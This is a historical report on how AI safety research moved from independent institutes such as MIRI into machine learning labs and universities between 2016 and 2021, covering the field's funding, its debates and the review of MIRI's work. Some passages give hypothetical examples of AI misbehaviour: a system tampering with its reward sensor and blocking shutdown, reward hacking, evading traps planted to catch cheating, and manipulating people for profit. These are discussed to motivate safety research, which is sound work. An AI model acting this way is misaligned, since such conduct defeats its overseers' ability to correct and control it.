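# How AI safety research moved into machine learning labs and universities, 2016–2021

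## Where AI safety research was done before 2016, and the case for moving it

AI safety research is technical work meant to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, by accident or through misuse. A large part of it is alignment, which concerns making a system try to do what its designers intend. In 2015 most full-time AI safety researchers worked at a few small institutes outside mainstream machine learning, the study of programs that learn from data. By the end of 2021 much of the work happened in university machine learning groups and in AI labs, the organizations that build leading AI systems (in this report, mainly DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic). New nonprofits independent of both universities and labs had also started to run machine learning experiments.

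Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, was the field's largest funder in these years. Its money came mainly from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. Much of the case for moving the research into machine learning labs and universities appeared publicly in 2016, in blog posts by Open Philanthropy's Holden Karnofsky and in papers and essays by a few young machine learning researchers.

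### The field in 2015

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, worked mostly on agent foundations, its mathematical research program on how an ideal reasoner should think and decide. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought AI safety to a wide public, worked at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford, where some researchers studied how AI systems might learn human preferences. Other projects could have tiny budgets. In *New funding for AI Impacts* (2015), Katja Grace announced two grants to her forecasting project totaling $58,010, enough for one part-time researcher until September 2016 and a little extra for workshops and the website.

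Few people with a career in mainstream AI took part, and for years Karnofsky read their absence as evidence against the institutes. When he first met MIRI's arguments in 2007, he guessed that the relevant experts had strong counterarguments that they were not bothering to write down. In 2012 he published his own best guess at one: future AI might work as a "tool" that people consult, whereas MIRI assumed an "agent" that pursues goals. *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (Karnofsky 2016) explains why he stopped believing that the experts had such counterarguments: he got to know machine learning researchers, saw how they received *Superintelligence*, and heard reports from a safety conference in Puerto Rico in January 2015. His longer account, Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, adds that his friends' colleagues in the field mostly lacked interest in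 the topic or feared that discussing it would make them look unserious, and did not have concrete reasons to dismiss the risk. This evidence was partly second-hand, but it led him to conclude that no existing academic field was "the locus of relevant expertise", so he could infer very little from the experts' silence.

The Puerto Rico conference also led to the first sizeable money for academics. Its organizer, the Future of Life Institute (FLI), was then an all-volunteer charity in Boston. After the conference it published an open letter calling for research on keeping AI robust and beneficial, signed by the founders of DeepMind and research leaders from Facebook, IBM and Microsoft. Elon Musk then gave $10 million. The institute called for proposals and received almost 300. On 1 July 2015 its president, Max Tegmark, announced in *And the winners are* (2015) that 37 teams would share about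 $7 million over three years. The average award was roughly $190,000; the largest, according to Engadget's *Elon Musk-backed project grants $7 million to AI researchers* (2015), was $1.5 million.

The winners listed in *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (Kumar, 2015) included projects at Berkeley and Oxford on learning people's preferences from their behavior, a MIRI project on superintelligent systems, a study of AI's economic effects, work on human control of weapons, and a joint Oxford-Cambridge policy center. Thomas Dietterich, then president of the main American AI association, won a grant to study how a learning system could notice that it faces a situation its designers never anticipated.

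Musk's money covered $6 million of the total. Open Philanthropy, which grew out of the charity evaluator GiveWell, added $1,186,000 after its staff decided that good proposals would otherwise go unfunded (GiveWell, *Future of Life Institute grant*, 2015). The staff valued the program chiefly as field-building, which means spending to increase the number, skill and standing of researchers on a subject rather than to buy a particular result. They believed it was the first grant program aimed explicitly at mainstream academic work on AI safety.

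The institute's grants reached only part of the mainstream. The institute capped overhead costs at 15% and advised finalists that requests under $100,000 stood a better chance, and some strong applicants from leading institutions withdrew between rounds. GiveWell had not asked them why, but suspected that the small sums on offer were part of the reason, and that their withdrawal partly explained why deep learning was somewhat under-represented among the winners. The field was also a very small social circle. The funder disclosed, among other relationships, that MIRI's executive director shared a house with two of GiveWell's research analysts.

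### Deep learning, and why it changed the question

Deep learning, the dominant method in AI throughout this period, trains neural networks with many layers. Each layer takes in numbers, combines them using adjustable weights and passes the results to the next. During training, the computer compares the network's final output with the right answer and changes every weight slightly to reduce the error, repeating this across a large set of examples. A network trained to tell dogs from cats therefore follows a rule that no person wrote and that is hard to read from the weights. In reinforcement learning, which researchers often combine with deep learning, the system learns by trial and error, receiving a numerical reward instead of a right answer.

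In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) passed on a list of recent results that had impressed academic researchers. In an annual image recognition contest, the best team's error rate fell from 28.2% in 2010, before any team used deep learning, to 3.6% in 2015, compared with 5.1% for a trained human. The error rate in transcribing a standard set of speech recordings fell from about 24% with an older method in 2011 to about 8% with deep networks in 2015. One system reached human-like scores on many Atari games without being tuned for each game, and in March 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, in four of five games.

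The breadth of the list mattered more than any single score, because a single, fairly simple approach had advanced several fields at once. Many people Karnofsky had talked to assumed that AI would instead advance through a very large number of specialized insights, one for each kind of task. He thought the evidence was compatible with that view, but he also saw a real possibility that deep learning plus one to three further breakthroughs of similar scope would let machines outperform people in a large number of intellectual domains. Anyone who took that possibility seriously had a reason to ask how deep learning systems might fail, and answering that question required people who trained such systems.

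### Karnofsky's case of May 2016

Open Philanthropy used the term "transformative AI" for AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Karnofsky estimated at least a 10% chance that it would arrive within 20 years, by 2036. He was moderately confident in that estimate, and highly confident that a thorough investigation would yield a chance of at least 1%.

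Surveys of AI researchers were consistent with the figure. In the one he found most useful, half of the respondents gave at least a 10% chance that machines would be able to do most human jobs by 2024. He gave this little weight because he believed that the respondents had mostly answered off the cuff. He relied instead on Open Philanthropy's technical advisors, machine learning researchers who advised it on grants, often while working at a lab or university. Three of them, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt, joined three other early-career researchers to list the "core open problems" of AI, the kinds of reasoning that people could do and machines could not. The list was not obviously long. Several of the problems seemed as though they might be solved by extending deep learning, and none clearly needed decades of trial and error. The group's combined guesses implied a probability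 of 10% or more.

Karnofsky acknowledged that this was thin evidence for such an important number. The three advisors were close friends of his, relatively junior, and not a representative sample. Prominent researchers disagreed with them. Andrew Ng, for example, had compared worrying about evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Karnofsky accepted that Ng might be right about some forms of AI, but he had found no systematic argument for delays of centuries.

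Karnofsky made the rest of the argument in a companion post, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. He argued that transformative AI could do global damage if someone misused it or if a powerful system pursued a badly specified goal. He did not think a catastrophic accident was likely overall, but he thought it was likely enough to matter given the stakes. Yet few people worked on the problem. Most of the handful of organizations that did were connected to effective altruism, a movement of people who try to do as much good as they can, and fairly few of their staff had real experience in mainstream AI research.

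Karnofsky wanted top machine learning researchers to take leading roles in safety research, but he thought their profession gave them little incentive to do so. He also worried that if a funder promoted lines of research without their input, the profession might take the whole subject less seriously. Open Philanthropy requested 35 conversations with researchers it did not know well, looking for sceptics in particular, and held 25. Most of the researchers it spoke to had not thought much about the subject. It met fewer strong sceptics than it expected, but a few well-known researchers whom it suspected of being highly sceptical declined to talk, so the sample was probably more sympathetic than the field as a whole.

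Karnofsky's biggest reservation had long been whether anyone could do useful work so early. He had put significant weight on the argument, which many researchers still found natural, that by the time transformative AI arrived, the important methods would have changed so much that earlier technical work would almost certainly be irrelevant. He changed his mind for two reasons. First, he cared most about the scenario in which transformative AI arrives within 20 years, which would leave less time for methods to change. Second, after discussing specific technical problems with researchers, he came to think that many were already worth working on, regardless of when transformative AI might arrive.

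One of his examples starts from the Atari player, which learns to choose controller moves that raise its score. A far more capable learner acting in the world could get the highest possible reward by altering the sensor that reports the reward and then preventing anyone from switching it off or changing it back. Formally, that solves the problem the designers set. The behavior might appear only once the system was sophisticated enough to find it, so a system could pass its tests and fail in use. Researchers could start on designs that avoid this before such a learner exists.

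Karnofsky also argued that even if the particular research proved useless, paying for it would increase the number of technically strong people who thought about the risks. This makes the case stronger but harder to check, because a funder who counts a larger field as success can't easily tell from the results that the research has failed. He listed other doubts, including that he and his advisors might be in an echo chamber and that the labs might do all the relevant work without philanthropic help.

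Holden Karnofsky later took a much stronger view of how much useful work was available. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, he says that safety work for years meant theorizing or persuasion with little feedback, and that he now sees large numbers of concrete projects with clear goals. He was then working at Anthropic, which had a stake in that answer.

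### "Concrete Problems in AI Safety"

In June 2016, a month after Karnofsky's posts, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) listed problems for mainstream machine learning researchers to work on. Amodei, Olah and Dan Mané were at Google Brain, Google's deep learning group. Steinhardt was at Stanford, Paul Christiano at Berkeley and John Schulman at OpenAI, and none of the six listed a safety institute as his affiliation.

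"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" defined an accident as unintended and harmful behavior that emerges from the poor design of a machine learning system, and it sorted accidents by where the design goes wrong. The designer may write down the wrong objective, which leads to side effects and reward hacking. The designer may know the right objective but lack a practical way to check it often, which is the problem of scalable oversight. Or the objective may be right but the learning process may cause harm, through reckless exploration or through data unlike the system's training data. The paper illustrated each of the five problems with a fictional office-cleaning robot and proposed experiments on each that researchers could run immediately.

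| Problem | What the cleaning robot might do | A proposed experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | Knock over a vase because that lets it clean faster | Have an agent move a block through randomly placed vases, and see whether it learns to avoid them without instructions |
| Reward hacking | Switch off its vision so that it sees no mess | Build simulated worlds in which an agent can distort its own perception to fake a high reward |
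| Scalable oversight | Throw away a stray cellphone along with the candy wrappers, because it can't ask about every object | Train an agent on Atari games while showing it the true reward only rarely |
| Safe exploration | Try out a wet mop on an electrical outlet | Build a set of toy worlds whose traps a careful agent could predict |
| Distributional shift | Use methods it learned in an office on a factory floor, where they are dangerous | Train a speech recognizer that knows when it is unsure about noisy or accented speech |

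The section on side effects is typical of "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". Penalizing a robot for breaking vases is easy, but nobody can list every object it might damage, so the paper discusses a general penalty for changing the environment. The simplest version subtracts from the reward a distance $d(s_i, s_0)$ between the room's present state and its initial state. A robot with this penalty would resist all change, including changes made by other people. A better version compares the future under the robot's plan with the future if it did nothing. This avoids penalizing the robot for changes that would have happened anyway, but "doing nothing" is hard to define, since stopping suddenly while carrying a heavy box is not passive. The paper leaves the problem open and suggests a first experiment.

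"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" turned a debate about superintelligence into a set of machine learning topics. Amodei and colleagues held that extreme scenarios were unnecessary for a productive discussion and tended to make it speculative and imprecise. They noted that MIRI had studied some of the same problems at a more philosophical level, without focusing much on modern machine learning. Where possible, they took their own examples from existing engineering. To illustrate reward hacking, they described an earlier experiment in which an evolutionary algorithm, meant to design a circuit that kept time, produced a radio that picked up the regular signal of a nearby computer. A graduate student could work on such problems without holding any opinion about machines that surpass people.

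The paper contains proposals and no new experimental results. It is also less independent of Karnofsky's case than it might appear. Amodei, Olah and Steinhardt were the advisors behind his 10% figure, the authors thanked him for helpful discussions, and in June he added a link to the paper to his May post as further reading on the technical challenges. An FLI grant had supported Christiano's work on it. The argument for moving safety research into labs and universities came from a small group of people, several of whom then made the move themselves.

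Another worry is that the restatement leaves out the problems specific to highly capable systems. A method that keeps a toy robot away from vases might fail on a system capable enough to find a way around it. Amodei and colleagues raised this themselves when they discussed planting deliberate weaknesses to catch a cheating system, since a sufficiently capable one might recognize the trap. In MIRI's own machine learning agenda, which covered eight research areas, Taylor et al. (2016) insisted that solutions must apply to systems much more capable than existing ones. A technique that works only because the system hasn't discovered some fact or thought of some strategy would not be enough in the long term. By then the two groups agreed more about what future AI might be like than about what would count as a solution. MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, a talk from the same year,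 grants that future general AI may plausibly share many qualities with present-day machine learning.

### Christiano's argument for prosaic alignment

In November 2016 Christiano used "prosaic" to describe general AI that people build without any fundamentally new idea about how intelligence works, roughly by scaling up and refining existing methods. Prosaic alignment is the project of aligning AI on the assumption that it will be built this way. Christiano put the chance of prosaic general AI at more than 10% and argued that prosaic alignment should probably be the largest focus of alignment research.

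Christiano argued that the makers of such a system would most likely train it by reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning can optimize a reward that a computer can easily calculate, such as profit, but nobody knew how to use it to carry out what people actually want. He imagined an automated company trained to maximize its profit. While the company is weak, its shareholders and the law can keep it in check, and everyone may gain. As it improves, they can no longer control it, and it could pursue profit by manipulating people or shaping government policy as readily as by selling cheaper goods. People could agree to use only deliberately limited systems, but anyone who broke the agreement would gain an advantage, and a few defectors might be enough to overtake the rest.

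Christiano next argued against the view that researchers should wait until they know more. By definition, prosaic AI brings no new insight into intelligence, so waiting would reveal mostly engineering details, and the alignment proposals of the time depended only weakly on those. Even if each possible set of details needed an entirely different solution, researchers could work on the most likely one. If its probability is *p*, knowing the truth in advance would speed up the work by a factor of at most 1/*p*, or four if *p* is one quarter. He also guessed that an hour of alignment research was worth perhaps ten times as much if AI arrived within 15 years, in which case present methods were also more likely to be the ones in use. Even if AI needed a new idea, it would probably share many techniques with prosaic AI.

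The main objection came from MIRI, where some researchers thought that aligning prosaic AI was probably infeasible. They believed that a safe system would require a much deeper understanding of intelligence than anyone had, and that building general AI without it would lead to disaster. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, later made the objection more specific. He argued that training a system for a behavior produces one that mostly conforms to it but has odd deviations, and that Christiano's plan to assemble large systems out of such parts would have to deal with those deviations.

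Christiano answered that it is very hard to show that a problem has no solution, because the claim covers every approach anyone might ever try. He added that if the problem is hopeless, the world needs to know, because AI developers would take a different path or a binding agreement seriously only on strong evidence. But if infeasibility is so hard to establish, that evidence may never arrive, and people may keep building in the meantime. The disagreement reflected different expectations about how hard the problem was. In a later interview, AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, he said he was optimistic partly because many algorithmic problems are either solvable within a century or provably impossible, and because he thought AI resembling current systems would be easier to align than MIRI believed. Argument alone was unlikely to settle the disagreement. Empirical alignment research,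 which trains and tests real models, could address part of it, but only for models that existed.

### Two claims to test

These arguments support two claims that people often made together. The first is that researchers do better safety work alongside capabilities research, which aims to make AI systems able to do more, because they can use the newest models and talk daily with the people who build them. The second is that safety needs to be respected within the machine learning profession, so that students and professors can choose the subject without looking unserious and many talented people enter the field.

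The claim about standing and the claim about working beside capabilities research could each hold without the other. A professor with a grant to study distributional shift may win the respect of colleagues without ever working on a leading model, while a safety team inside a company may have access to every model it wants but publish little that the profession reads. Karnofsky's evidence from 2016 bears mostly on standing. Christiano's argument gives a reason to study present-day methods, but if alignment depends only weakly on engineering details, as he held, researchers did not yet need to work in an AI lab to make progress. The claim about working beside capabilities research therefore had weaker support in 2016. Working there also carried a risk that gaining standing did not, since safety researchers may help their capabilities colleagues build faster.

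## The Machine Intelligence Research Institute: an independent nonprofit under review

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. For years it mostly wrote and spoke about the risks of advanced AI. In 2013 it took its present name and turned to full-time technical research, and in 2015 it spent $1.65 million. As an independent nonprofit, it could choose problems that no academic department would have chosen, but it had no obvious peers to judge the results. Open Philanthropy tried to do so in 2016, and its review is the most detailed public assessment of a safety institute from this period.

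### Logical uncertainty, an example of agent foundations

In their work on agent foundations, MIRI's researchers left questions of speed for later. One of the main problems they studied was logical uncertainty, or how sure a reasoner with limited time should be of a mathematical statement it can't yet prove or refute.

The 10^100th digit of π either is or isn't a 5, but nobody has time to calculate it. Ordinary probability theory works well for ignorance about the world, such as whether a hidden coin shows heads, but it fails here. Under its rules, if statement A logically implies statement B, then P(A) ≤ P(B). A reasoner who is certain of the axioms of arithmetic must therefore give probability 1 to everything that follows from them and probability 0 to everything they rule out. The only permitted probabilities that the digit is a 5 are 0 and 1, and the reasoner has no way to tell which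 is correct. A sensible person who had looked at many digits of π and seen each of 0 through 9 about equally often would give a probability of 1/10.

*Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews* (2016), by MIRI's executive director, Nate Soares, sets out two requirements for a better theory. It should respect the logical relations that the reasoner already knows, so that the probabilities of "the digit is 5" and "the digit is 3" never add up to more than 1. It should also learn from patterns, so that after enough digits it treats 5 and 3 as equally likely. MIRI had a paper on each requirement, but the simplest methods for meeting them conflicted. In 2016 its researchers found a way to meet both, which they called logical induction. It treats each probability as the price of a share that pays $1 if the statement is true. The prices must not allow any trader with a reasonably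 fast strategy to make unlimited profits while risking only a limited sum. If "the digit is 5" sold for 20 cents for digit after digit, a trader could keep profiting by selling, so the price has to fall towards 10 cents.

The method is far too slow for practical use, but Soares did not consider this a problem. He did not expect advanced AI to run on formal logic. He argued that any general AI will have to reason about more than it has time to deduce, and that people are unlikely to make such reasoning reliable without understanding in principle how it works. He hoped that a theory of logical uncertainty would help the designers of advanced systems as probability theory already helps machine learning researchers.

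### How the review worked

MIRI sent Open Philanthropy the five papers or results that it considered most noteworthy from the previous 18 months. Four concerned logical uncertainty, and the fifth concerned reflection, the problem of how a system can reason reliably about computations like its own. Open Philanthropy had asked MIRI to favour work by newer staff, because it wanted to know what an additional researcher would contribute. This also excluded older work that Paul Christiano, one of the reviewers, might have helped to write.

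The four technical advisors were Christiano, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt. Two of them reviewed each of the four written papers. Open Philanthropy also commissioned reviews from seven computer science professors and one graduate student. Logical induction was still confidential and not written up, so only Christiano and Open Philanthropy's Daniel Dewey assessed it, after an in-person presentation. Dewey separately spent about 100 hours trying to understand why the research should matter for safety. The staff and advisors then met for a full day to compare impressions.

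Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made relatively limited progress on agent foundations, and that the program had little potential to reduce risks from AI compared with other research the funder might support. It called the second judgment "particularly tentative", and some advisors thought that a version of the research could be very valuable if someone pursued it well. But the advisors strongly agreed that the research was especially unlikely to help if transformative AI arrived within 20 years through deep learning, the scenario that Holden Karnofsky cared about most.

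Most reviewers found the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive. Open Philanthropy summarized its advisors' view by comparing the total output to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor. The advisors thought a supervised student would have done substantially more in that time. The comparison covers only the papers under review, and the advisors had little information for judging the most important of the five results.

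### What MIRI predicted, and what it replied

Before the reviews came in, Open Philanthropy asked Soares to forecast them. He expected most outside reviewers to find the mathematics correct and the point of it unclear. Soares gave probabilities for three grades, "bad", "meh" and "good":

| Paper | Forecast for outside reviewers (bad / meh / good) | What the reviewers thought |
|---|---|---|
| *Inductive Coherence*, on respecting logical relations | 20% / 60% / 20% | Not an important result |
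| *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays*, on learning from patterns | 35% / 57% / 8% | Not an important result; one reviewer could not verify the main proof |
| *Optimal Predictors*, an unfinished draft on approximating answers | 40% / 35% / 25% | Very mixed |
| *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL*, on a proof-checking program that reasons about its own proofs | 25% / 65% / 10% | Technically impressive, according to its one outside reviewer |

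He correctly predicted the general reaction but misjudged which paper would be the exception. The paper on reflection did best, though he had given it only a 10% chance of being rated "good" by an outside reviewer. He had also said that he would be surprised if reviewers found serious technical flaws. One outside reviewer found gaps in a central proof but suspected that it could be repaired, and Jessica Taylor of MIRI posted clarifications.

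MIRI also predicted that reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made real progress, unless they had much more time for discussion than the process allowed. If that is right, a bad review would be about as likely for good work as for poor work, so the reviews carry little information. Open Philanthropy reported the prediction and said it had found no compelling alternative beyond the long conversations it was already having. Without informative reviews, MIRI had the problem that outsiders could hardly tell it apart from a group doing unimportant work.

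Soares accepted many of the criticisms. He agreed that neither of the two papers on logical uncertainty was compelling on its own, and said their value lay in the conflict between their methods, which had led to logical induction. In MIRI's announcement of the grant (2016), he called the criticisms reasonable, but said the new result made him more confident than the reviewers that the earlier papers had been steps in the right direction.

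One exchange shows how much the two sides disagreed about what good research was. An advisor gave the example of Q-learning, a popular reinforcement learning method that tends to overestimate how good its options are. Researchers had found a variant that corrects this, and it had then improved the performance of deep learning systems. The advisor wanted more work like that, on whether a particular system behaves reasonably with the computing power it has. Soares agreed that such work was worthwhile, but expected machine learning researchers to do it anyway. He thought MIRI could add more by working on problems that suited no existing field. He attributed the disagreement to his beliefs that aligning very capable systems without a principled understanding of their reasoning would be much harder than the advisors expected, and that basic research was more likely than they thought to change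 which kind of advanced AI people built first.

### Did the reviewers' employers matter?

By the time MIRI announced the grant, Amodei had moved from Google Brain to OpenAI, and by the following year Christiano had joined him there. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum objected in 2017 that all four advisors either had a background in machine learning or favored it as a route to alignment. The commenter added that Open Philanthropy had not sought similarly critical advisors when it made its grant to OpenAI. Another commenter replied that Christiano knew MIRI's work as well as anyone outside MIRI, and had started with its approach before moving towards machine learning.

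The details of the review only partly support the suspicion. Christiano, who was about to join a lab, tended to be the most optimistic of the advisors about MIRI. The outside academics, whom the funder chose for their expertise in the papers' subjects, were also mostly unimpressed, so lab employees were not alone in their low opinion of the papers' quality. But Open Philanthropy used the outside reviews to judge MIRI's progress, while the four advisors and the funder's staff judged that agent foundations mattered less than other safety research. A shared belief that advanced AI would grow out of deep learning could have shaped that second judgment without anyone favoring an employer. A panel that included researchers on logic or decision theory would have tested it better.

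### Why $500,000

Open Philanthropy considered a grant of about $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have let MIRI hire four to six more full-time researchers. It chose $500,000 for one year, with a strong chance of renewal, and said it could have defended any figure from zero to $1.5 million a year. It wanted the amount to signal that it saw substantial value in MIRI but did not endorse it strongly enough to meet its full needs. The sum was close to what Open Philanthropy expected to offer good, though not the best, academic applicants.

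Much of the case for funding MIRI at all had little to do with its papers. MIRI had written in depth about the problem of giving AI the right goals as early as 2001, when very few others did. It had inspired or helped other researchers whose work the funder valued. It might also increase the number of people working on safety, and its unusual pessimism could help the field notice how standard approaches might go wrong. The funder also doubted its own judgment, since so few people were qualified to evaluate the work. Part of the money compensated MIRI's senior staff for their time.

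Open Philanthropy's reservations about MIRI bear on both claims behind the move into labs and universities, one about standing and the other about working beside capabilities research. It believed that MIRI's "idiosyncratic and undiplomatic" way of communicating had often made mainstream researchers more dismissive of the alignment problem, or afraid to work on it in case colleagues associated them with MIRI. It also complained that only one recent hire, Taylor, had hands-on machine learning experience. Open Philanthropy thought safety research would go best when closely tied to the newest machine learning work, but it described this as an intuition it shared with its advisors, and noted that nobody yet knew what safety research the labs would produce.

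### Dewey's doubts in 2017

Open Philanthropy had promised to explain its view of the research itself, and Dewey did so the next year in *My current thoughts on MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" work* (Dewey, 2017). He discussed the largest part of agent foundations, which includes logical uncertainty, reflection and decision theory. As he summarized the case for this work, advanced AI will have a huge impact, and people may be unable to intervene once it is capable enough. If its designers have no satisfying account of how it should reason and decide, they will make many mistakes, and even small ones could be catastrophic, so researchers should first understand what they are doing. He and his colleagues had spent more than 100 hours trying to write more detailed versions of this argument and had found none that persuaded them.

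Dewey agreed with much of this, and also thought existing theories of ideal reasoning were inadequate. But he doubted that the research would produce anything engineers could apply. He knew of no case in which a complete mathematical description of ideal reasoning had helped anyone design or fix a real AI system. The best-known example, AIXI, describes a perfect agent with unlimited computing power. Two accomplished machine learning researchers had told him that it inspired them, but he thought this was a much weaker benefit than the one MIRI hoped for. He also thought more AI researchers would have taken up the work if it were very promising. Given these doubts, he estimated a 20% or so chance that mature research of this kind would significantly help people build aligned AI, assuming they did relatively little other alignment research.

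He then halved the figure to about 10%, because he expected other research to make MIRI's unnecessary. He had most hope for training systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve, an idea he took largely from Christiano. A harmful decision would then have to result from a series of steps that people endorsed. Even a rough understanding of human wishes would be enough for the system to work out that people do not want it to kill them.

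Dewey raised an objection to one of his own arguments. He believed that MIRI's work on decision theory was a significant advance in philosophy, yet few professional philosophers had taken it up. Good work by outsiders could evidently go unnoticed, perhaps by AI researchers too. He discounted this objection because the reviewers had understood the papers and praised one of them, and because other MIRI ideas had caught on at Berkeley. He wanted MIRI's research to continue at about its current size but was ambivalent about funding more.

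Soares replied that he had in mind early design choices that look minor but prove very hard to undo, and that MIRI did not expect every small bug to cause a catastrophe. In the 1970s, for example, the designers of the programming language C chose to mark the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length, which still causes security holes. He also said that no single disaster scenario motivated the work on logical uncertainty, since he expected a better understanding of how systems reason to help with many kinds of failure.

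Another commenter on Dewey's post argued that Christiano's approach looked better than MIRI's only because fewer people had tried to find fault with it. Christiano answered that his proposals were concrete enough to write as code, which made them easier to criticize, and that many of their problems would eventually arise for MIRI as well. Someone else complained that MIRI's researchers had no way to learn from experiments. Dewey thought they could, for instance by trying to use their theory to explain the failures of systems like AlphaGo, which have to estimate the results of calculations they don't have time to finish.

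Dewey's doubt about the theory's practical use has held up well. The leading AI systems of the following years were large neural networks, and their makers tuned them with human feedback, not with a theory of ideal reasoning. His expectation that training on human judgment would make the theory unnecessary is harder to assess, because it depends on how such training works on systems far more capable than people.

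### MIRI's own machine learning agenda

MIRI had already started to hedge in May 2016, when it announced a new machine learning program and assigned Taylor, Patrick LaVictoire and Andrew Critch, half of its research team, to it for at least a year (MIRI, 2016). In slides for a workshop that August, published by MIRI (2016), Taylor started from much the same scenario as Karnofsky, in which AI built with methods like those of the time might arrive within 20 years. Taylor also assumed that people could usefully study how to build an AI that carries out particular large tasks.

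The agenda paper, which MIRI's *New paper* (2016) introduced in July, named two main obstacles: specifying the right objective, and designing systems that stay safe when the objective is slightly wrong. One of its eight research areas, mild optimization, addresses the second obstacle. A powerful optimizer searches for the single highest-scoring action, which often exploits an error in the score. Taylor had proposed a "quantilizer", which starts from a range of ordinary actions, such as those a person might take, and picks at random from the best-scoring fraction *q* of them. If *q* is one tenth, each action is at most ten times as likely as it was in the original range, so the expected harm is at most ten times as high. This gives real protection if ordinary actions are very safe, but it also limits how much better than a person the system can do.

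The program produced few results before it lost its staff. In August 2016, MIRI expected "modest progress" from Taylor, LaVictoire, Critch, Stuart Armstrong and Ryan Carey (MIRI 2016). LaVictoire and Taylor left in 2017, and Critch moved to the new Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. MIRI then did little further work on the agenda. Open Philanthropy had warned that MIRI might have less of an advantage in work that overlapped with ordinary machine learning, but the program ended too early to tell whether this was true.

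Several researchers moved between independent research and the labs, in both directions. Christiano, who had written papers with MIRI staff, was at OpenAI by 2017. Evan Hubinger interned at OpenAI, joined MIRI in 2019 and later went to Anthropic. MIRI also recruited from outside the labs. Commenters on Dewey's post noted that Abram Demski, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Sam Eisenstat, all contributors to an online forum on agent foundations, had joined since the 2016 grant.

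### Secrecy, and a research program that failed

In November 2018 Soares announced that MIRI would keep most of its new research private by default and publish a result only after deciding that it was safe and worthwhile. Its staff had begun new lines of work in 2017, some of which involved a good deal of programming. MIRI feared that a better understanding of intelligence would help people build more capable AI before anyone could align it. Soares also thought that researchers would think more freely if they did not have to ask whether each idea was safe to share, and that writing for outsiders took time from research.

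MIRI's worry about helping capabilities research made sense if its insights were as powerful as it hoped. But withholding its results removed the main evidence others could use to judge its work, only two years after reviewers had found its public papers hard to assess. MIRI also gave up on earning standing in the machine learning profession, since students and professors can't build on results they can't read.

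In December 2020 MIRI reported that the new research had largely failed. Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to keep it as the institute's main effort and began looking for other plans. Because most of the work was private, outsiders could not tell whether the ideas were wrong, the problems too hard or the team too small. Some researchers kept publishing on agent foundations, and in 2021 MIRI offered to pay for a dataset for training language models.

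### Why the grants grew

Open Philanthropy's support rose through all of this:

| Grant | Amount | Period | What decided the size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $500,000 | One year | Reservations about the research, set against MIRI's other contributions |
| October 2017 | $3,750,000 | Three years | A very positive review of logical induction, and less concern about what a large grant would signal |
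| February 2019 | $2,652,500, including a later addition | Two years | The pooled judgments of a committee |
| 2020 | $7,703,750 | Two years | The pooled judgments of the same committee |

The best evidence for the value of MIRI's research is a review that helped persuade Open Philanthropy to increase its funding in 2017. According to Open Philanthropy, a machine learning researcher with an outstanding reputation in the field, who also cared about AI safety, had reviewed logical induction very positively. In 2016 the funder had found nobody of comparable standing who was as excited about MIRI's technical work. On balance, its advisors' opinions still left it sceptical, but it now had a firmer basis for thinking that the research had a nontrivial chance of being extremely valuable. It had also made more grants to other safety researchers, so a large one to MIRI no longer looked like a special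 endorsement. It aimed to cover about half of MIRI's budget. The review came from one anonymous person, but it shows that someone with a background in machine learning could admire the work.

The later increases are much weaker evidence about the research. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2019) states that the funder saw the basic pros and cons much as before, and that its committee for effective altruism support set the amount. Open Philanthropy gave the same explanation in 2020. Neither page reports a new technical assessment, although in 2016 the funder had planned a deeper one after two years. It had also said then that it would be unlikely to keep renewing its support without a stronger case for the research. MIRI (2020) calculated that the new grant, plus the remainder of the 2019 grant, came to $4.38 million a year, or roughly 60% of its expected budget.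 That was almost nine times the annual amount in 2016. Most of the new research was secret when the funder raised its support, and by the end of 2020 MIRI had judged that research a failure.

### From research to a call to stop

Unlike the people who had moved into the labs, MIRI's leaders concluded from these years that all alignment research, including their own, was progressing too slowly. In early 2024 MIRI made policy work and public communication its priorities, and in September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for the general public that calls for an international halt to developing more capable AI.

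Their argument against prosaic alignment starts from the fact that nobody programs a neural network's goals directly. Many different goals could produce good behavior on the training examples. The differences may matter only when the system is powerful enough to have options it lacked in training, and by then people may be unable to correct it. Dewey had partly answered this argument in 2017. He expected some failures to appear in weaker systems, where researchers could learn from them, but he accepted that others would appear only in very capable systems. MIRI worries most about this second kind.

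*What just happened?*, an essay from August 2026, supports a related complaint from MIRI, that safety researchers in the labs sped up the technology they feared. It argues that researchers who took a practical approach to alignment played a major part in advancing AI capabilities and helped the three leading companies race towards general AI. If that is right, working in the labs did serious harm, but it does not follow that agent foundations would have succeeded with more money or more people. MIRI no longer bases its case on that hope. It wants governments to stop the race, so it now has to persuade people who will not read its technical research.

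## The Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley

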